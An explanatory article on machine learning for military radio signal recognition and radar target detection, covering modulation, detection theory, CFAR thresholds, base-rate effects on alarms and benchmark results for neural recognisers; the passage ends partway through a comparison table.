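# Military and security uses of AI for recognising radio signals and detecting radar targets

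## Radio signals, radar echoes and what machines are asked to recognise

Signal recognition and radar detection are long-standing tasks in military electronics. In signal recognition, a receiver picks up a transmission, and an operator or machine works out what kind of signal it is and who sent it. In radar detection, a radar sends out a pulse, and an operator or machine decides whether the returning energy shows an aircraft, a ship or nothing of interest. People once did much of this by ear and by eye. Engineers then wrote explicit rules for computers, and researchers now increasingly replace those rules with neural networks trained on recorded examples. The users are armed forces, security services and spectrum regulators, which license and police radio frequencies.

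### Radio waves, modulation and noise

A radio wave is an electromagnetic wave with a frequency between roughly 3 kilohertz and 300 gigahertz. A transmitter starts with a plain sine wave at a chosen frequency, called the carrier. To send information, it varies the carrier's amplitude (its height), phase (its position within the cycle) or frequency, a process called modulation. FM broadcasting varies the frequency smoothly with the sound, while digital radio switches between a fixed set of states, called symbols, thousands or millions of times a second.

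Engineers plot the symbols as points on a plane, where distance from the centre stands for amplitude and angle stands for phase. PySDR's *Digital Modulation*, a chapter of an online textbook on software-defined radio, shows the common schemes this way. Binary phase shift keying (BPSK) has two points on opposite sides of the centre, so each symbol carries one bit. Quadrature phase shift keying (QPSK) has four points spaced evenly round a circle, so each symbol carries two bits. 16-QAM, a form of quadrature amplitude modulation, varies both amplitude and phase. Its sixteen points usually form a square grid, and each symbol carries four bits.

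For a machine that has to work out the modulation from the signal alone, the main evidence is whether this picture shows two, four or sixteen clumps of points. Noise scatters the received points around their proper places. The points of 16-QAM sit much closer together than those of BPSK at the same power, so they overlap at lower noise levels. The signal's travel time also rotates the picture by an unknown angle, and a small mismatch between the sender's and receiver's frequencies makes it keep rotating slowly during the recording.

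The receiver records the signal as I/Q samples, pairs of numbers that give the coordinates of a point on this plane at successive instants. The amplitude is √(I² + Q²) and the phase is the angle whose tangent is Q/I. PySDR's *IQ Sampling* gives the example of I = 0.7 and Q = −0.4, which yield an amplitude of 0.806 and a phase of −29.7 degrees. A receiver with a sample rate of 2 megahertz stores two million such pairs every second. It removes the carrier before sampling, because otherwise a signal at 2.4 gigahertz would need 4.8 billion samples a second and an expensive converter.

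Whether these methods work depends largely on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the signal's power divided by the noise power. Engineers express it in decibels (dB), as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. The SNR is 0 dB when the two powers are equal, 10 dB when the signal is ten times stronger than the noise, and 20 dB when it is a hundred times stronger. Negative values mean that the noise is stronger, which usually makes the signal hard to detect, according to PySDR's *Noise and Random Variables*.

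### How a radar reads an echo

A pulsed radar transmits a short burst and then listens for echoes. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the distance to the target is that speed multiplied by the delay before the echo, then halved because the pulse travels out and back. According to *Radar Fundamentals* (Showman, 2011), an echo after one microsecond comes from 150 metres away and an echo after one millisecond from 150 kilometres.

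The radar repeats the pulse at a regular interval, and the choice of interval involves trade-offs. *Pulse Radars & Ambiguity*, a course reading from the US Air Force Academy, gives the example of a bomber 200 kilometres from a radar that sends 800 pulses a second. The echo arrives after the next pulse has gone out, so the radar places the bomber at 12.5 kilometres. Real radars switch between several pulse rates to resolve such errors, which is one reason their transmissions are hard for a listener to identify.

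Radar echoes are weak because the energy spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back. The power per square metre falls with the square of the distance on each leg, and the target scatters back only a little of what reaches it. The received power therefore falls with the fourth power of range, so doubling a radar's reach takes sixteen times the transmitted power or an equivalent improvement elsewhere. Stealth design shortens the range at which a radar can detect a target by reducing the target's echoing area. In the worked example in USAFA ECE's *The Radar Range Equation*, a radar detects a target with an echoing area of one square metre at 472 kilometres, and one with a thousandth of that area at about 84 kilometres.

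A target's weak echo arrives mixed with clutter, the unwanted echoes from everything else the beam touches. O'Donnell (2002), in a lecture course at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, lists ground, sea, rain, birds, ground traffic and chaff, the reflective material that aircraft drop to confuse radars. Clutter can exceed the target's echo by more than 50 dB, a factor of 100,000, and it changes with terrain and weather. The standard remedy uses the Doppler effect. A moving object shifts the frequency of its echo, so the radar can filter out echoes from the stationary ground, but this works less well on rain, chaff and birds because they also move. The radar then compares the remaining signal with a threshold. O'Donnell's *Introduction to Radar Systems* defines noise that crosses the threshold as a false alarm and a target that stays under it as a miss, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases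 false alarms.

### Four recognition tasks

Researchers use "signal recognition" loosely for several jobs that differ in what the machine receives and what it has to decide.

| Task | What the machine receives | What it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulation recognition | Somebody else's transmission | Which modulation the sender used | A monitoring station finds that an unknown signal is QPSK and not 16-QAM |
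| Emitter identification | Somebody else's transmission | Which type of transmitter, or which individual device, sent it | A receiver tells apart twelve radios of the same model |
| Radar detection | Echoes of its own radar's pulse | Whether there is a target or only noise and clutter | A coastal radar separates a small boat from wave crests |
| Target recognition | Echoes of its own radar's pulse | What kind of object the target is | An air-defence radar decides between a drone and a bird |

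The main difference between these tasks is whose signal they use. Modulation recognition and emitter identification use other people's transmissions, while radar detection and target recognition use echoes of the radar's own. Someone listening to another person's transmission does not know the waveform in advance and has no control over it. A radar's own waveform is normally known exactly, so the system can search for that shape, but it has to find it in clutter. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, a survey by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), makes the same distinction but notes that passive radars, which use echoes of transmissions they do not control, may also have to recognise the waveform.

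An aircraft listening for a radar can often detect it well before the radar detects the aircraft, because the radar's pulse makes only one trip to reach the aircraft, so its strength falls only with the square of the distance.

### One signal through the chain

A radar warning receiver tells an aircrew which radars are pointing at them, and is an example of how the listening tasks work together. USAFA ECE's *Electromagnetic Support* describes the usual design.

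The receiver must first detect the signal. It typically uses four small antennas to cover all directions and a frequency range tens of gigahertz wide. This wide range reduces sensitivity, because every tenfold increase in bandwidth admits about 10 dB more noise. The receiver can still detect a radar's main beam because the beam is strong when it arrives. But a radar that spreads its energy thinly can stay below the noise, and a heat-seeking missile emits no radio waves at all. The Academy therefore teaches its cadets that a threat may be present even when the display shows nothing.

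The receiver then stores a short record of each pulse, with its time of arrival, frequency, duration, direction and strength. Thousands of these records arrive every second in a single stream that mixes all the radars in view. Sorting them into one group per radar is called de-interleaving. *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026) calls it the first and most critical stage of the processing. The classical method groups pulses that share a frequency, direction and duration, then measures the gap between successive pulses in each group. That gap, the pulse repetition interval, is the most informative number the receiver obtains.

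The modulation inside each pulse also helps identify the radar. Some radars send a plain burst at one frequency, others a chirp that sweeps across a band, and others a coded sequence of phase changes. The processor compares the whole description with its threat library, a stored list of known emitters and their signal parameters, to identify the radar. It also estimates what the radar is doing. If the signal from a 10-gigahertz radar keeps a steady direction and grows stronger while the interval between pulses shortens from 1 millisecond to 0.1, the radar has probably stopped searching and begun to track the aircraft. The receiver then displays a warning and can cue a jammer, chaff or decoys.

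An early mistake in this chain affects every later step. For example, two harmless search radars might lie in the same direction, use nearly the same frequency and each send a pulse every millisecond. If the sorting step puts them in one group and their pulses happen to alternate evenly, the group has a pulse every half millisecond. The library search may then return a different radar, or the processor may read the faster rate as the start of tracking. The sorting step can also split a modern radar that changes frequency from pulse to pulse into several groups, and the display then shows radars that do not exist. Better classification cannot correct either error, because the classifier receives only the groups. Even if errors at each step were independent, five steps that are each right 90% of the time would all be right only 59% of the time.

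De-interleaving remains hard for learned systems too. Agnihotri and Kaur tested a neural network on simulated pulse streams, which researchers use because real intercepts are mostly secret. Each 256-pulse window included signals from about nine active radars on average. Their best version reached an F1 score of 0.58 out of 1. The score falls when a group includes pulses from other radars or misses some of its own.

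Communication signals go through a similar sequence, but their modulation has a more direct use, because a receiver needs it to turn the signal back into bits. Some researchers merge steps to recognise modulation on crowded bands. In *Hierarchical Feature Integration for Multi-Signal Automatic Modulation Recognition*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one network to find several overlapping signals and recognise their modulations together.

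### Who uses it, and why they want automation

Aircrews and ships' crews use radar warning to learn of immediate threats. Signals intelligence services listen to the same bands for longer and record every emitter in full detail, and their work fills the threat libraries that warning receivers depend on. Jamming crews need to know a waveform to disrupt it efficiently. Air defence relies on radar detection and target recognition. Drone defence can use all four tasks, because a drone may be detected by its radio link or its echo. Spectrum enforcement officers look for unlicensed or faulty transmitters, and Huang and colleagues cite interference with civil aviation's ground-to-air radio as a case where knowing the modulation helps to find the source.

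These users all have to deal with a large volume of signals. *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* (2026) attributes the growing demand for fast, autonomous recognition to congestion made worse by the spread of connected devices. An expert can recognise signals well by studying spectra and waveforms on a screen, but not within the seconds that a warning allows. Agnihotri and Kaur's system processed more than 15,000 pulses a second. Adversaries' equipment has also become less predictable. In *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out that radars built around software can change their parameters with every pulse, which breaks older sorting methods, and that a single such platform could imitate several radars at once.

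### Training and testing a neural network

The first recognisers were hand-built. Huang and colleagues credit Liedtke with the basic method, published in 1984. It computes a few statistics of the signal, such as how often each amplitude, frequency and phase occurs, and finds the known modulation with the most similar statistics. An engineer chooses these statistics, whereas a neural network learns its own during training.

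A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network used for modulation recognition in *CorteXforge* (Joly, Cardoso and Gorce, 2026) has 4.9 million parameters, a typical size for the task. It takes in 1,024 I/Q samples and outputs 24 probabilities, one for each modulation it can recognise. The parameters start out random, so the network's first answers are random too.

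Training requires a large set of recordings, each labelled with the correct answer. The computer runs a batch of them through the network and calculates a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs were. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so the loss is much larger when the network is confident and wrong. The computer then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, adjusts them all slightly, and moves on to the next batch. Joly and colleagues allowed up to a hundred passes through the data.

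A network with millions of parameters can fit quirks of its training examples that don't hold for other data, so researchers test it on examples it wasn't trained on. Joly and colleagues used 70% of one simulated dataset for training, 15% for validation (which guides choices such as when to stop training), and the last 15% for a final test.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test examples that the network labels correctly. A confusion matrix gives more detail, with one row for each true class and one column for each possible answer. The invented figures below are for a recogniser tested on 100 signals of each kind.

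| True modulation | Answer: BPSK | Answer: QPSK | Answer: 16-QAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| QPSK | 3 | 85 | 12 |
| 16-QAM | 1 | 29 | 70 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and add up to 253 out of 300, an accuracy of 84%. Nearly all the errors are mix-ups between QPSK and 16-QAM, which the overall accuracy doesn't show. The recogniser is therefore excellent for a user who only needs to find BPSK but poor for one who needs to find 16-QAM.

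Accuracy also depends on the mixture of signals in the test. Joly and colleagues' network scored 61.4% on a simulated test set with signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) from −20 to 30 dB. Figures above 90% are common in this field, and the same network exceeded 90% at high SNR, but at the low end of the range the signal is much weaker than the noise. Random guessing among the 24 modulations would score about 4%.

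Performance depended on noise in the same way in White and colleagues' emitter identification test. They bought twelve software-defined radios of one model in a single batch, had each transmit radar-like pulses in an echo-free room, and trained networks to tell the units apart by small flaws in their hardware. The best network reached an F1 score above 0.98 at 25 dB. At 10 dB its score was 0.71 on plain pulses and 0.57 on chirps, and near 0 dB it did little better than guessing. Even the good scores are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers used the test pulses to choose which version of the network to keep, when they should have used a separate validation set.

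Both of these tests used training and test data from the same source. In use, the data often come from a different source and differ statistically from the training data, which is called distribution shift. Joly and colleagues measured its effect by testing their trained network, unchanged, on real transmissions of the same 24 modulations between radios in a shielded room. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 23.2%. The confusion matrix showed that the network gave the same handful of answers for many different modulations, and accuracy no longer rose steadily with signal strength, so noise alone cannot explain the drop.

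Emitter identification has a subtler version of the problem, because every recording carries traces of the receiver and the room as well as the transmitter, and a network may learn to rely on those instead. So that others could check for this, White and colleagues recorded their twelve radios through four different receiver channels, on two days, and once more after heating the radios on a hot plate at 70 °C for about five minutes. Their own published scores come from one channel and one session.

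## What detection theory says about errors

Some recognition errors come from flaws in the recogniser, but others are unavoidable because noise can make one signal look exactly like another. Detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with decisions from noisy measurements, lets engineers calculate the unavoidable error rate. It also provides rules that achieve this rate under stated conditions. Engineers relied on such rules for decades before neural networks, and many radars still use them.

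### The best possible recogniser

Huang and colleagues write the received signal as

r = G(Q_k, η) + n

Here Q_k is one of K candidate modulations and n is noise. The term η covers everything else unknown to the listener that shapes the signal, such as the channel's effect on strength and phase, the frequency mismatch between the two radios and the timing of the symbols. G is the process that turns all this into the received samples r. Modulation recognition means working back from r to Q_k without knowing η or n.

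No rule makes fewer errors on average than choosing the modulation that is most probable given the recording, because that choice minimises the chance of error for each recording. By Bayes' theorem, a modulation's probability given the recording is proportional to its likelihood multiplied by its prior. The likelihood, p(r | Q_k), is how probable the recording r would be if the sender had used modulation Q_k, and the prior is how common Q_k is. A listener with no information about priors usually treats them as equal and picks the modulation with the highest likelihood, which is called the maximum-likelihood rule.

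The likelihood is easy to calculate when the channel is known. Each sample is then one of the modulation's points plus Gaussian noise. The likelihood of one sample is proportional to the average of exp(−d²/N₀) over all the points, where d is the distance from the sample to each point and N₀ is the noise power. The likelihood of a sequence of samples is the product of their individual likelihoods.

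For example, suppose BPSK has points at 1 and −1 on the horizontal axis, QPSK has the same two points plus two on the vertical axis, and the signal has twice the power of the noise. A sample at (0.1, 0.9) lies near one of the points that only QPSK has. Its likelihood is 0.255 under QPSK and 0.028 under BPSK, which favours QPSK by nine to one. A sample at (0.9, 0.1) lies near a point that both share, but it favours BPSK by nearly two to one, because BPSK sends that point half the time and QPSK only a quarter of the time. Each sample is weak evidence, but a hundred are usually enough to tell the two apart.

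Ozdemir, Varshney and colleagues (2012), in *Asymptotic Properties of Likelihood Based Linear Modulation Classification Systems*, prove that the error rate of this rule falls to zero at any SNR as the number of symbols grows. Over a long recording, the average log-likelihood of the true modulation exceeds that of every other candidate by a fixed positive amount. That amount is smaller for a weaker signal, so the listener needs a longer recording to reach the same error rate.

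On short recordings, no recogniser, learned or otherwise, can be more accurate on average than this rule. Dobre, Abdi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Automatic Modulation Classification Techniques*, simulated the rule on BPSK and QPSK signals of 100 symbols each, and it was right 97.5% of the time at −3 dB. A much higher score on the same signals would point to a mistake in the test.

### What the unknowns cost

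The 97.5% accuracy depends on knowing the signal's phase, timing, frequency and strength exactly. When Dobre and colleagues gave the signals a random phase and left the rule unchanged, it measured distances to points in the wrong places, and its accuracy fell to 63%, where guessing would score 50%.

One remedy is to average the likelihood over all possible phases. This is still optimal if the assumed distribution of phases is correct, but it takes a lot of computation. Because all the samples share one unknown phase, the averaged likelihood is not a product of the samples' individual likelihoods. The exact formula sums over every possible sequence of symbols, and 100 QPSK symbols have 4¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10⁶⁰. Engineers can avoid the sum by integrating over the phase numerically, but every further unknown adds a dimension to the integral.

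Another remedy is to estimate the phase, strength and noise power separately for each candidate modulation, and then compare the likelihoods. Ozdemir and colleagues prove that this version's error rate also falls to zero, assuming that the timing and frequency offsets are known and that the channel stays constant throughout a long recording. They could not prove the same for a single receiver that either averages over the unknowns or uses quicker, rougher estimates.

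The rougher estimates can require a much stronger signal. Dobre and colleagues compared tests that separate 16-QAM from V.29, a different 16-point scheme. The likelihood rule reached 99% accuracy at a signal-to-noise ratio of 7 dB when all signal parameters were known, 9 dB with a maximum-likelihood estimate of the phase, and 19 dB with a quick estimate of the phase.

A simple test that takes little computation can tell BPSK from QPSK without knowing the phase. Squaring a complex sample doubles its angle. Both BPSK points then land in the same place, so their squares add up, while the squares of QPSK points land on opposite sides and cancel. The size of the sum doesn't depend on the phase. In the survey's simulations, this test reached 96% at −2 dB, so an unknown phase raises the required signal-to-noise ratio by only about 1 dB if the test allows for it. A timing error, however, raised the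 ratio the same test needed by 13 dB.

A frequency mismatch also makes the test fail, because the squares then rotate during the recording and cancel even for BPSK. At a million symbols a second, a mismatch of 5 kilohertz makes them cancel within 100 symbols. That is about two parts per million of a 2.4-gigahertz carrier, and cheap radios often differ by more. Fading also makes the signal's strength and phase wander as the sender, the receiver or nearby reflecting objects move, so the listener can't always make up for a weak signal by recording for longer.

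### One expert feature, worked through

Because of these costs, many engineers gave up the full likelihood and used a few statistics that the unknowns affect less. A well-known example comes from Swami and Sadler (2000), in *Hierarchical digital modulation classification using cumulants*. Cumulants are combinations of averages that describe the shape of a distribution. The normalised fourth-order cumulant C42 is

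C42 = (E|y|⁴ − |E y²|² − 2(E|y|²)²) / (E|y|²)²

where y is a sample and E means the average over the signal. The first term measures how much the amplitude varies, and the second is the squaring test again. For signals scaled to a power of 1, the denominator is 1 and the arithmetic is short.

| Modulation | Average fourth power of amplitude | Squaring term | C42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 2 = −2 |
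| QPSK | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 2 = −1 |
| 16-QAM | 1.32 | 0 | 1.32 − 0 − 2 = −0.68 |
| 64-QAM | 1.38 | 0 | 1.38 − 0 − 2 = −0.62 |

The classifier measures C42 and picks the modulation with the nearest theoretical value, as *Low Complexity Kolmogorov-Smirnov Modulation Classification* (2011) describes. Dividing C42 by the squared power removes the effect of signal strength, and a fixed phase cancels out of every term. Some related cumulants depend on the phase. According to *Automatic Modulation Classification using a Waveform Signature* (2024), Swami and Sadler dealt with this by taking their absolute values, which can make some modulations harder to separate.

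Gaussian noise adds nothing to the numerator, because its cumulants above the second order are zero. It does add power to the denominator, which the receiver has to subtract. Without that correction, a 16-QAM signal at 15 dB would give about −0.64, which is closer to the value for 64-QAM than to its own. A frequency mismatch causes a larger error. Over a long recording, it averages the squaring term to zero, so BPSK gives −1, the same value as QPSK.

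Even with every correction in place, 16-QAM and 64-QAM are hard to tell apart. Their values differ by 0.061, so the boundary between them lies only 0.030 from each. *Channel Access Method Classification For Cognitive Radio Applications* (Laghate, Urriza and Cabric, 2017) calculates that an estimate from J noise-free symbols of known power has a variance of about 1.38/J for 16-QAM and 1.39/J for 64-QAM. (Swami and Sadler's formula had left out a term and gave 9.54/J for 16-QAM.) For the classifier to be right 95% of the time, the boundary must lie 1.645 standard deviations from each value, which takes about 4,000 symbols. Separating 16-QAM from QPSK equally reliably takes about 150, because the gap is five times wider and the number of symbols needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

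A receiver can reduce the 4,000 symbols to about 900 by dividing by the power it measured on the same symbols, because the errors in the two measurements partly cancel. Noise then raises the requirement to about 2,000 symbols at 10 dB and about 100,000 at 0 dB. The network that Joly and colleagues tested took in 1,024 samples at a time, which is only a few hundred symbols at several samples per symbol. A recogniser that separates these two modulations from such a short recording must be using more than C42. *Low Complexity Kolmogorov-Smirnov Modulation Classification* recommends using even higher-order cumulants, which need much more computation, for dense constellations.

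Using cumulants also reduces sensitivity somewhat. In Dobre and colleagues' simulations, a cumulant test needed a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 dB to tell BPSK from QPSK with 96% accuracy, 6 dB more than the squaring test. But the timing error that raised the squaring test's requirement by 13 dB raised the cumulant test's by only 2 dB.

### Setting a radar's threshold

A radar detector chooses between two hypotheses, target or no target. A missed target and a false alarm have very different consequences, and nobody knows in advance how likely a target is at a given spot, so picking the more probable hypothesis is rarely practical. The Neyman-Pearson rule, proved in 1933, does not require knowing how likely a target is. The engineer fixes an acceptable false alarm rate, and the test that detects the most targets at that rate compares the likelihood ratio of the two hypotheses with a threshold.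 For an ordinary echo in noise, this means comparing the received power with a threshold.

The I and Q parts of receiver noise are independent and Gaussian, so the noise power follows an exponential distribution. If its average is μ, noise alone exceeds a threshold T with probability e^(−T/μ). For a false alarm rate of one in a million, T must be 13.8 times μ.

In practice μ changes with direction, distance and weather. A fixed threshold would cause too many false alarms in some places and miss targets in others, so radars use constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detectors, which adjust the threshold to the surroundings. The basic type, the cell-averaging detector, divides the radar's range into cells. For each cell it tests, it averages the power in N nearby reference cells, skipping the immediate neighbours in case the target's echo spills into them. It multiplies this average, Z, by a constant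 α to get the threshold.

The constant follows from a short calculation. For a given Z, the probability that noise in the tested cell exceeds αZ is e^(−αZ/μ). Z is the sum of N independent reference powers divided by N, so this expression is a product of N factors, one for each reference cell. The average of each factor over the exponential distribution is 1/(1 + α/N). The false alarm rate is therefore

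Pfa = (1 + α/N)^(−N), which gives α = N(Pfa^(−1/N) − 1)

The formula in *CFAR based NOMP for Line Spectral Estimation and Detection* (2022), which covers the largest of many tested cells, reduces to the same expression for a single cell. The noise level μ no longer appears in this expression, so the false alarm rate stays the same however strong the background is.

With 16 reference cells and a false alarm rate of one in a million, the multiplier α is 16 × (10^0.375 − 1), or about 21.9. It would be 13.8 if the noise level were known exactly. The difference of about 2 dB comes from estimating the background from only 16 cells, and *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018) calls it the CFAR loss. Because echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, a loss of 2 dB shortens the detection range by about 11%. Using 13.8 with 16 reference cells would produce about 47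 false alarms per million cells instead of one.

More reference cells reduce the loss, to about 1 dB for 32 cells and 0.5 dB for 64. *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* (2017) notes that this detector is the best of its kind for exponential clutter, and that its performance approaches that of a detector with a known noise level as the number of reference cells grows. But a longer window is more likely to include cells from a different kind of background.

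### Where the constant rate fails

*A Note on the Bayesian Approach to Sliding Window Detector Development* (2018) states the assumptions behind the calculation. The powers in all the cells, including the tested cell when it holds no target, must be independent and follow the same distribution. For the cell-averaging formula, that distribution must also be exponential.

Other targets break the first condition. If one of the 16 reference cells contains an echo 100 times stronger than the noise, the average and the threshold both rise about sevenfold, or nearly 9 dB. The detector can then miss a weaker target nearby.

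A coastline or the edge of a rain shower causes the opposite error, too many false alarms. Suppose the tested cell and half the reference cells lie in clutter ten times stronger than the noise, and the other half lie in clear air. The threshold is then too low for the clutter, and the false alarm rate rises from one in a million to about 360 in a million.

Engineers have developed many variants to deal with these cases, each with its own weakness. *CT-CFAR* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. Some detectors average the cells on each side of the tested cell separately. Using the larger average protects against clutter edges but hides targets that are close together, and using the smaller one does the reverse. Ordered-statistic detectors sort the reference cells by power and take, for example, the twelfth smallest of 16 as the estimate. Up to four strong echoes in the window then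 do little harm, but the engineer has to guess in advance how many there will be.

The exponential assumption fails for sea clutter. A single breaking wave can dominate a small radar cell, and long swells make the average power rise and fall from cell to cell. Strong echoes are therefore much more common than an exponential distribution predicts. Suppose one cell in a hundred contains a wave whose average echo is ten times that of the calm water around it. The detector with 16 reference cells would report about 13% of these waves as targets. The overall false alarm rate would then be about 0.13%, more than a thousand times the design value. Raising the threshold enough to suppress the waves would also hide a periscope or a small boat.

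A detector can keep a constant false-alarm rate in sea clutter if its designer knows the clutter's distribution. *Multipulse Order Statistic Constant False Alarm Rate Detector in Pareto Background* (2019) derives a detector for the Pareto distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than the exponential does. The constant rate is guaranteed only while the sea's echoes follow the Pareto distribution.

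### Rare threats and false alarms

Even with a low, constant false alarm rate, most alarms can be false when threats are rare. Suppose a monitoring system receives 10,000 emissions an hour, of which 5 come from threats. It flags 99% of the threats and 1% of everything else. In an average hour it flags about 5 threats and 100 harmless emissions, so under 5% of its alarms are real. On average, the operator gets an alarm every 34 seconds and a real one every 12 minutes.

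In a test with equal numbers of threats and harmless signals, the same system would be 99% accurate, and 99% of its alarms would be real. The only difference is how rare threats are. An alarm multiplies the odds that a signal is a threat by 99, but those odds start at about 1 to 2,000, so they rise only to about 1 to 20.

Catching more threats would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real, which would stay under 5% even if the system caught every threat. Cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share to 33%, and getting it to half would require a false-flag rate of one in 2,000. Requiring two flags in a row would raise it to 83% if the errors were independent, but they often aren't, because a civilian radar that resembles a threat once will probably resemble it again a second later.

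Whether such a system is useful depends on how much harm missed threats and false alarms cause. An aircrew may accept many false warnings if one missed missile radar could destroy the aircraft, but the crew may also stop reacting to warnings if 19 out of 20 are false. Overall accuracy doesn't help with this choice, because a system that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.95% of the time, compared with 99% for the system described here.

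### What a learned rule gives up

Huang and colleagues describe neural networks as another way to approximate the Bayes rule. With unlimited training data and a perfect fit, a network trained on the usual loss would output the exact probability of each modulation given the recording. Nobody would have to write down η or integrate over it, because the training examples would already include the variation in phase, timing and fading. This is an advantage when the channel is too complicated for a formula.

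However, those probabilities would reflect the mixture of signals and channels in the training set. If that set contained equal numbers of threats and harmless signals, an output of 99% would correspond to a true probability of under 5% in the monitoring example. An engineer who knows the true proportions can correct for this if the outputs are accurate for the training mixture, but networks are often overconfident. There is no similar correction for a channel that the training data did not cover. With limited data and imperfect training, there is also no proof that the error rate falls to zero as recordings get longer, or that it comes close to the likelihood ceiling.

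Learned radar detectors lose the constant false alarm rate as well. The noise level cancelled out of the cell-averaging formula only because the distribution of the noise power was known. The distribution of a network's output is not known, so engineers have to set its threshold from recordings without targets, and the resulting false alarm rate holds only for similar backgrounds. Zhu and colleagues point out that the training data for DL-CFAR, which they call the first neural-network CFAR detector, came mostly from echo-free rooms, which lack the random noise and interference of real surroundings.

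Classical and learned recognisers are also limited because they usually choose from a fixed list of modulations. If the sender uses one that isn't on the list, the standard maximum-likelihood rule still selects one that is. Dobre and colleagues left out the option of declaring a signal unrecognisable because they found no published work on it.

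## Laboratory tests of learned modulation recognition

Researchers have to measure a learned recogniser's error rate because no theorem gives it. They nearly always test under matched conditions, with training and test signals from the same simulator or the same pair of radios.

### From 1,024 samples to 24 probabilities

*Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (O'Shea, Roy and Clancy, 2017) describes a convolutional network simple enough to follow layer by layer. Its input is a grid with two rows, one for I and one for Q, and 1,024 columns, one for each sample. The computer first scales every recording to the same power, so the network can't use signal strength as a clue.

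The first layer applies 64 filters, each a short set of weights that slides along the recording. At each position the computer multiplies the nearby I and Q values by the weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero. For example, a filter with weights of −1, 0 and 1 on the I row and zeros on the Q row gives a large output wherever I rises sharply. Training sets the weights, so engineers don't choose which patterns the filters detect. Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so it can detect its pattern anywhere in the recording. The layer's output is a grid of 64 rows by 1,024 columns.

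Max pooling then keeps the larger of each pair of neighbouring values in a row, which halves the length to 512. The network applies convolution and pooling seven times in all, leaving 64 rows of eight values. Filters in later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so they cover longer stretches of signal. If each filter is three columns wide, each of the eight final columns depends on about 380 original samples.

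The 512 remaining values pass through two layers of 128 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of all the values from the previous layer. The final layer produces 24 scores, one per modulation. A function called softmax turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all 24 results. If QPSK scores 5, 8PSK scores 3 and the other 22 modulations score 0, QPSK gets a probability of 78%, 8PSK gets 11% and each of the others gets about 0.5%.

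O'Shea and colleagues also built a residual network, which has shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. Each layer then learns only a correction to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train. They compared both networks with a baseline of decision trees that used 28 hand-chosen statistics, including cumulants. On 11 common modulations at high SNR, the residual network was right 99.8% of the time, the plain network 98.3% and the baseline 94.6%.

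The gap was wider on a harder set of 24 modulations with a moderate frequency mismatch between sender and receiver. The residual network could match the baseline's accuracy with signals nearly 6 dB weaker, and at high SNR it was about 20 percentage points more accurate. The mismatch lowered the baseline's accuracy but slightly raised the network's, probably because the more varied examples reduced overfitting.

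The network's accuracy was close to guessing with fewer than about 4,000 training examples, and it kept improving up to about a million. Each doubling of the recording length added about 3 percentage points, though the gains shrank beyond 512 samples.

### Recurrent, transformer and hybrid designs

A convolutional filter covers only a short stretch of its input at a time. Recurrent networks process the samples in order and carry stored numbers from one step to the next. In the most common type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), learned gates control what the network adds to this memory, erases from it and passes on. This memory suits modulations such as frequency shift keying, where the information lies in how the signal changes over time. The drawback is speed, because each step needs the result of the one before it.

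Transformers use attention. For every position in the signal, the network calculates how relevant every other position is, then averages them, weighted by relevance. It can therefore compare symbols at opposite ends of a recording in one step. Huang and colleagues point out that transformers build in fewer assumptions about signals than convolutional networks do, so they need more training data.

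Hybrid designs usually use convolutional layers to pick out local patterns, followed by recurrent or attention layers. One widely used hybrid, MCLDNN, applies separate filters to I, to Q and to both together, then passes the results to an LSTM. *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that stretches or compresses each signal to four lengths and gives each version to its own small convolutional network. Another network sets the weight of each of the four for that signal, and a transformer processes the combined result.

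*Automatic Modulation Classification with Deep Neural Networks* (Harper, Thornton and Larson, 2023) describes a simpler change. O'Shea and colleagues' network passes on every value of each filter's output, whereas Harper and colleagues' network passes on only the mean and variance over time. Harper's network can therefore accept recordings of any length, which is useful for short bursts.

### The RadioML datasets

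Most of these designs have been compared on RadioML, a family of public datasets that O'Shea and his collaborators began releasing in 2016. The most widely used early version, 2016.10a, has 11 modulations and recordings of 128 samples. The 2018 version has 24 modulations, 1,024 samples per recording and 26 SNR levels from −20 to 30 dB. It has 4,096 recordings of each modulation at each level, or about 2.5 million altogether. The US Army also ran a public contest in blind signal classification in 2018, in which teams had to label signals without being told how they had been sent.

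Papers usually report both peak and average accuracy on the 2018 set, and the two differ greatly. Harper and colleagues' best network was right 98.9% of the time at 22 dB, its best SNR, but only 63.7% of the time averaged over all 26 levels. As with Joly and colleagues' network, the average includes levels where the noise hides almost everything. Accuracy is about 4% at the lowest levels and stops rising somewhere above 8 dB. If the network guessed on the six levels below −8 dB and was 99% right on the eleven above 8 dB, it would need to average about 60% on the nine levels in between to reach 63.7%.

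Even a network that made no mistakes from −8 dB upwards would average only 78% if it had to guess below that. The peak score, by contrast, overstates performance against an adversary, who will try not to provide the strong, clean signal it is measured on.

Wang and colleagues trained six networks on the 2018 set with the same division of the data:

| Network | Parameters | Average over all SNRs | Best single SNR |
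|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (residual) | 164,000 | 60.3% | 95.9% |
| AMC-Net | 2,042,000 | 62.1% | 96.1% |
| MCLDNN | 408,000 | 62.2% | 97.2% |
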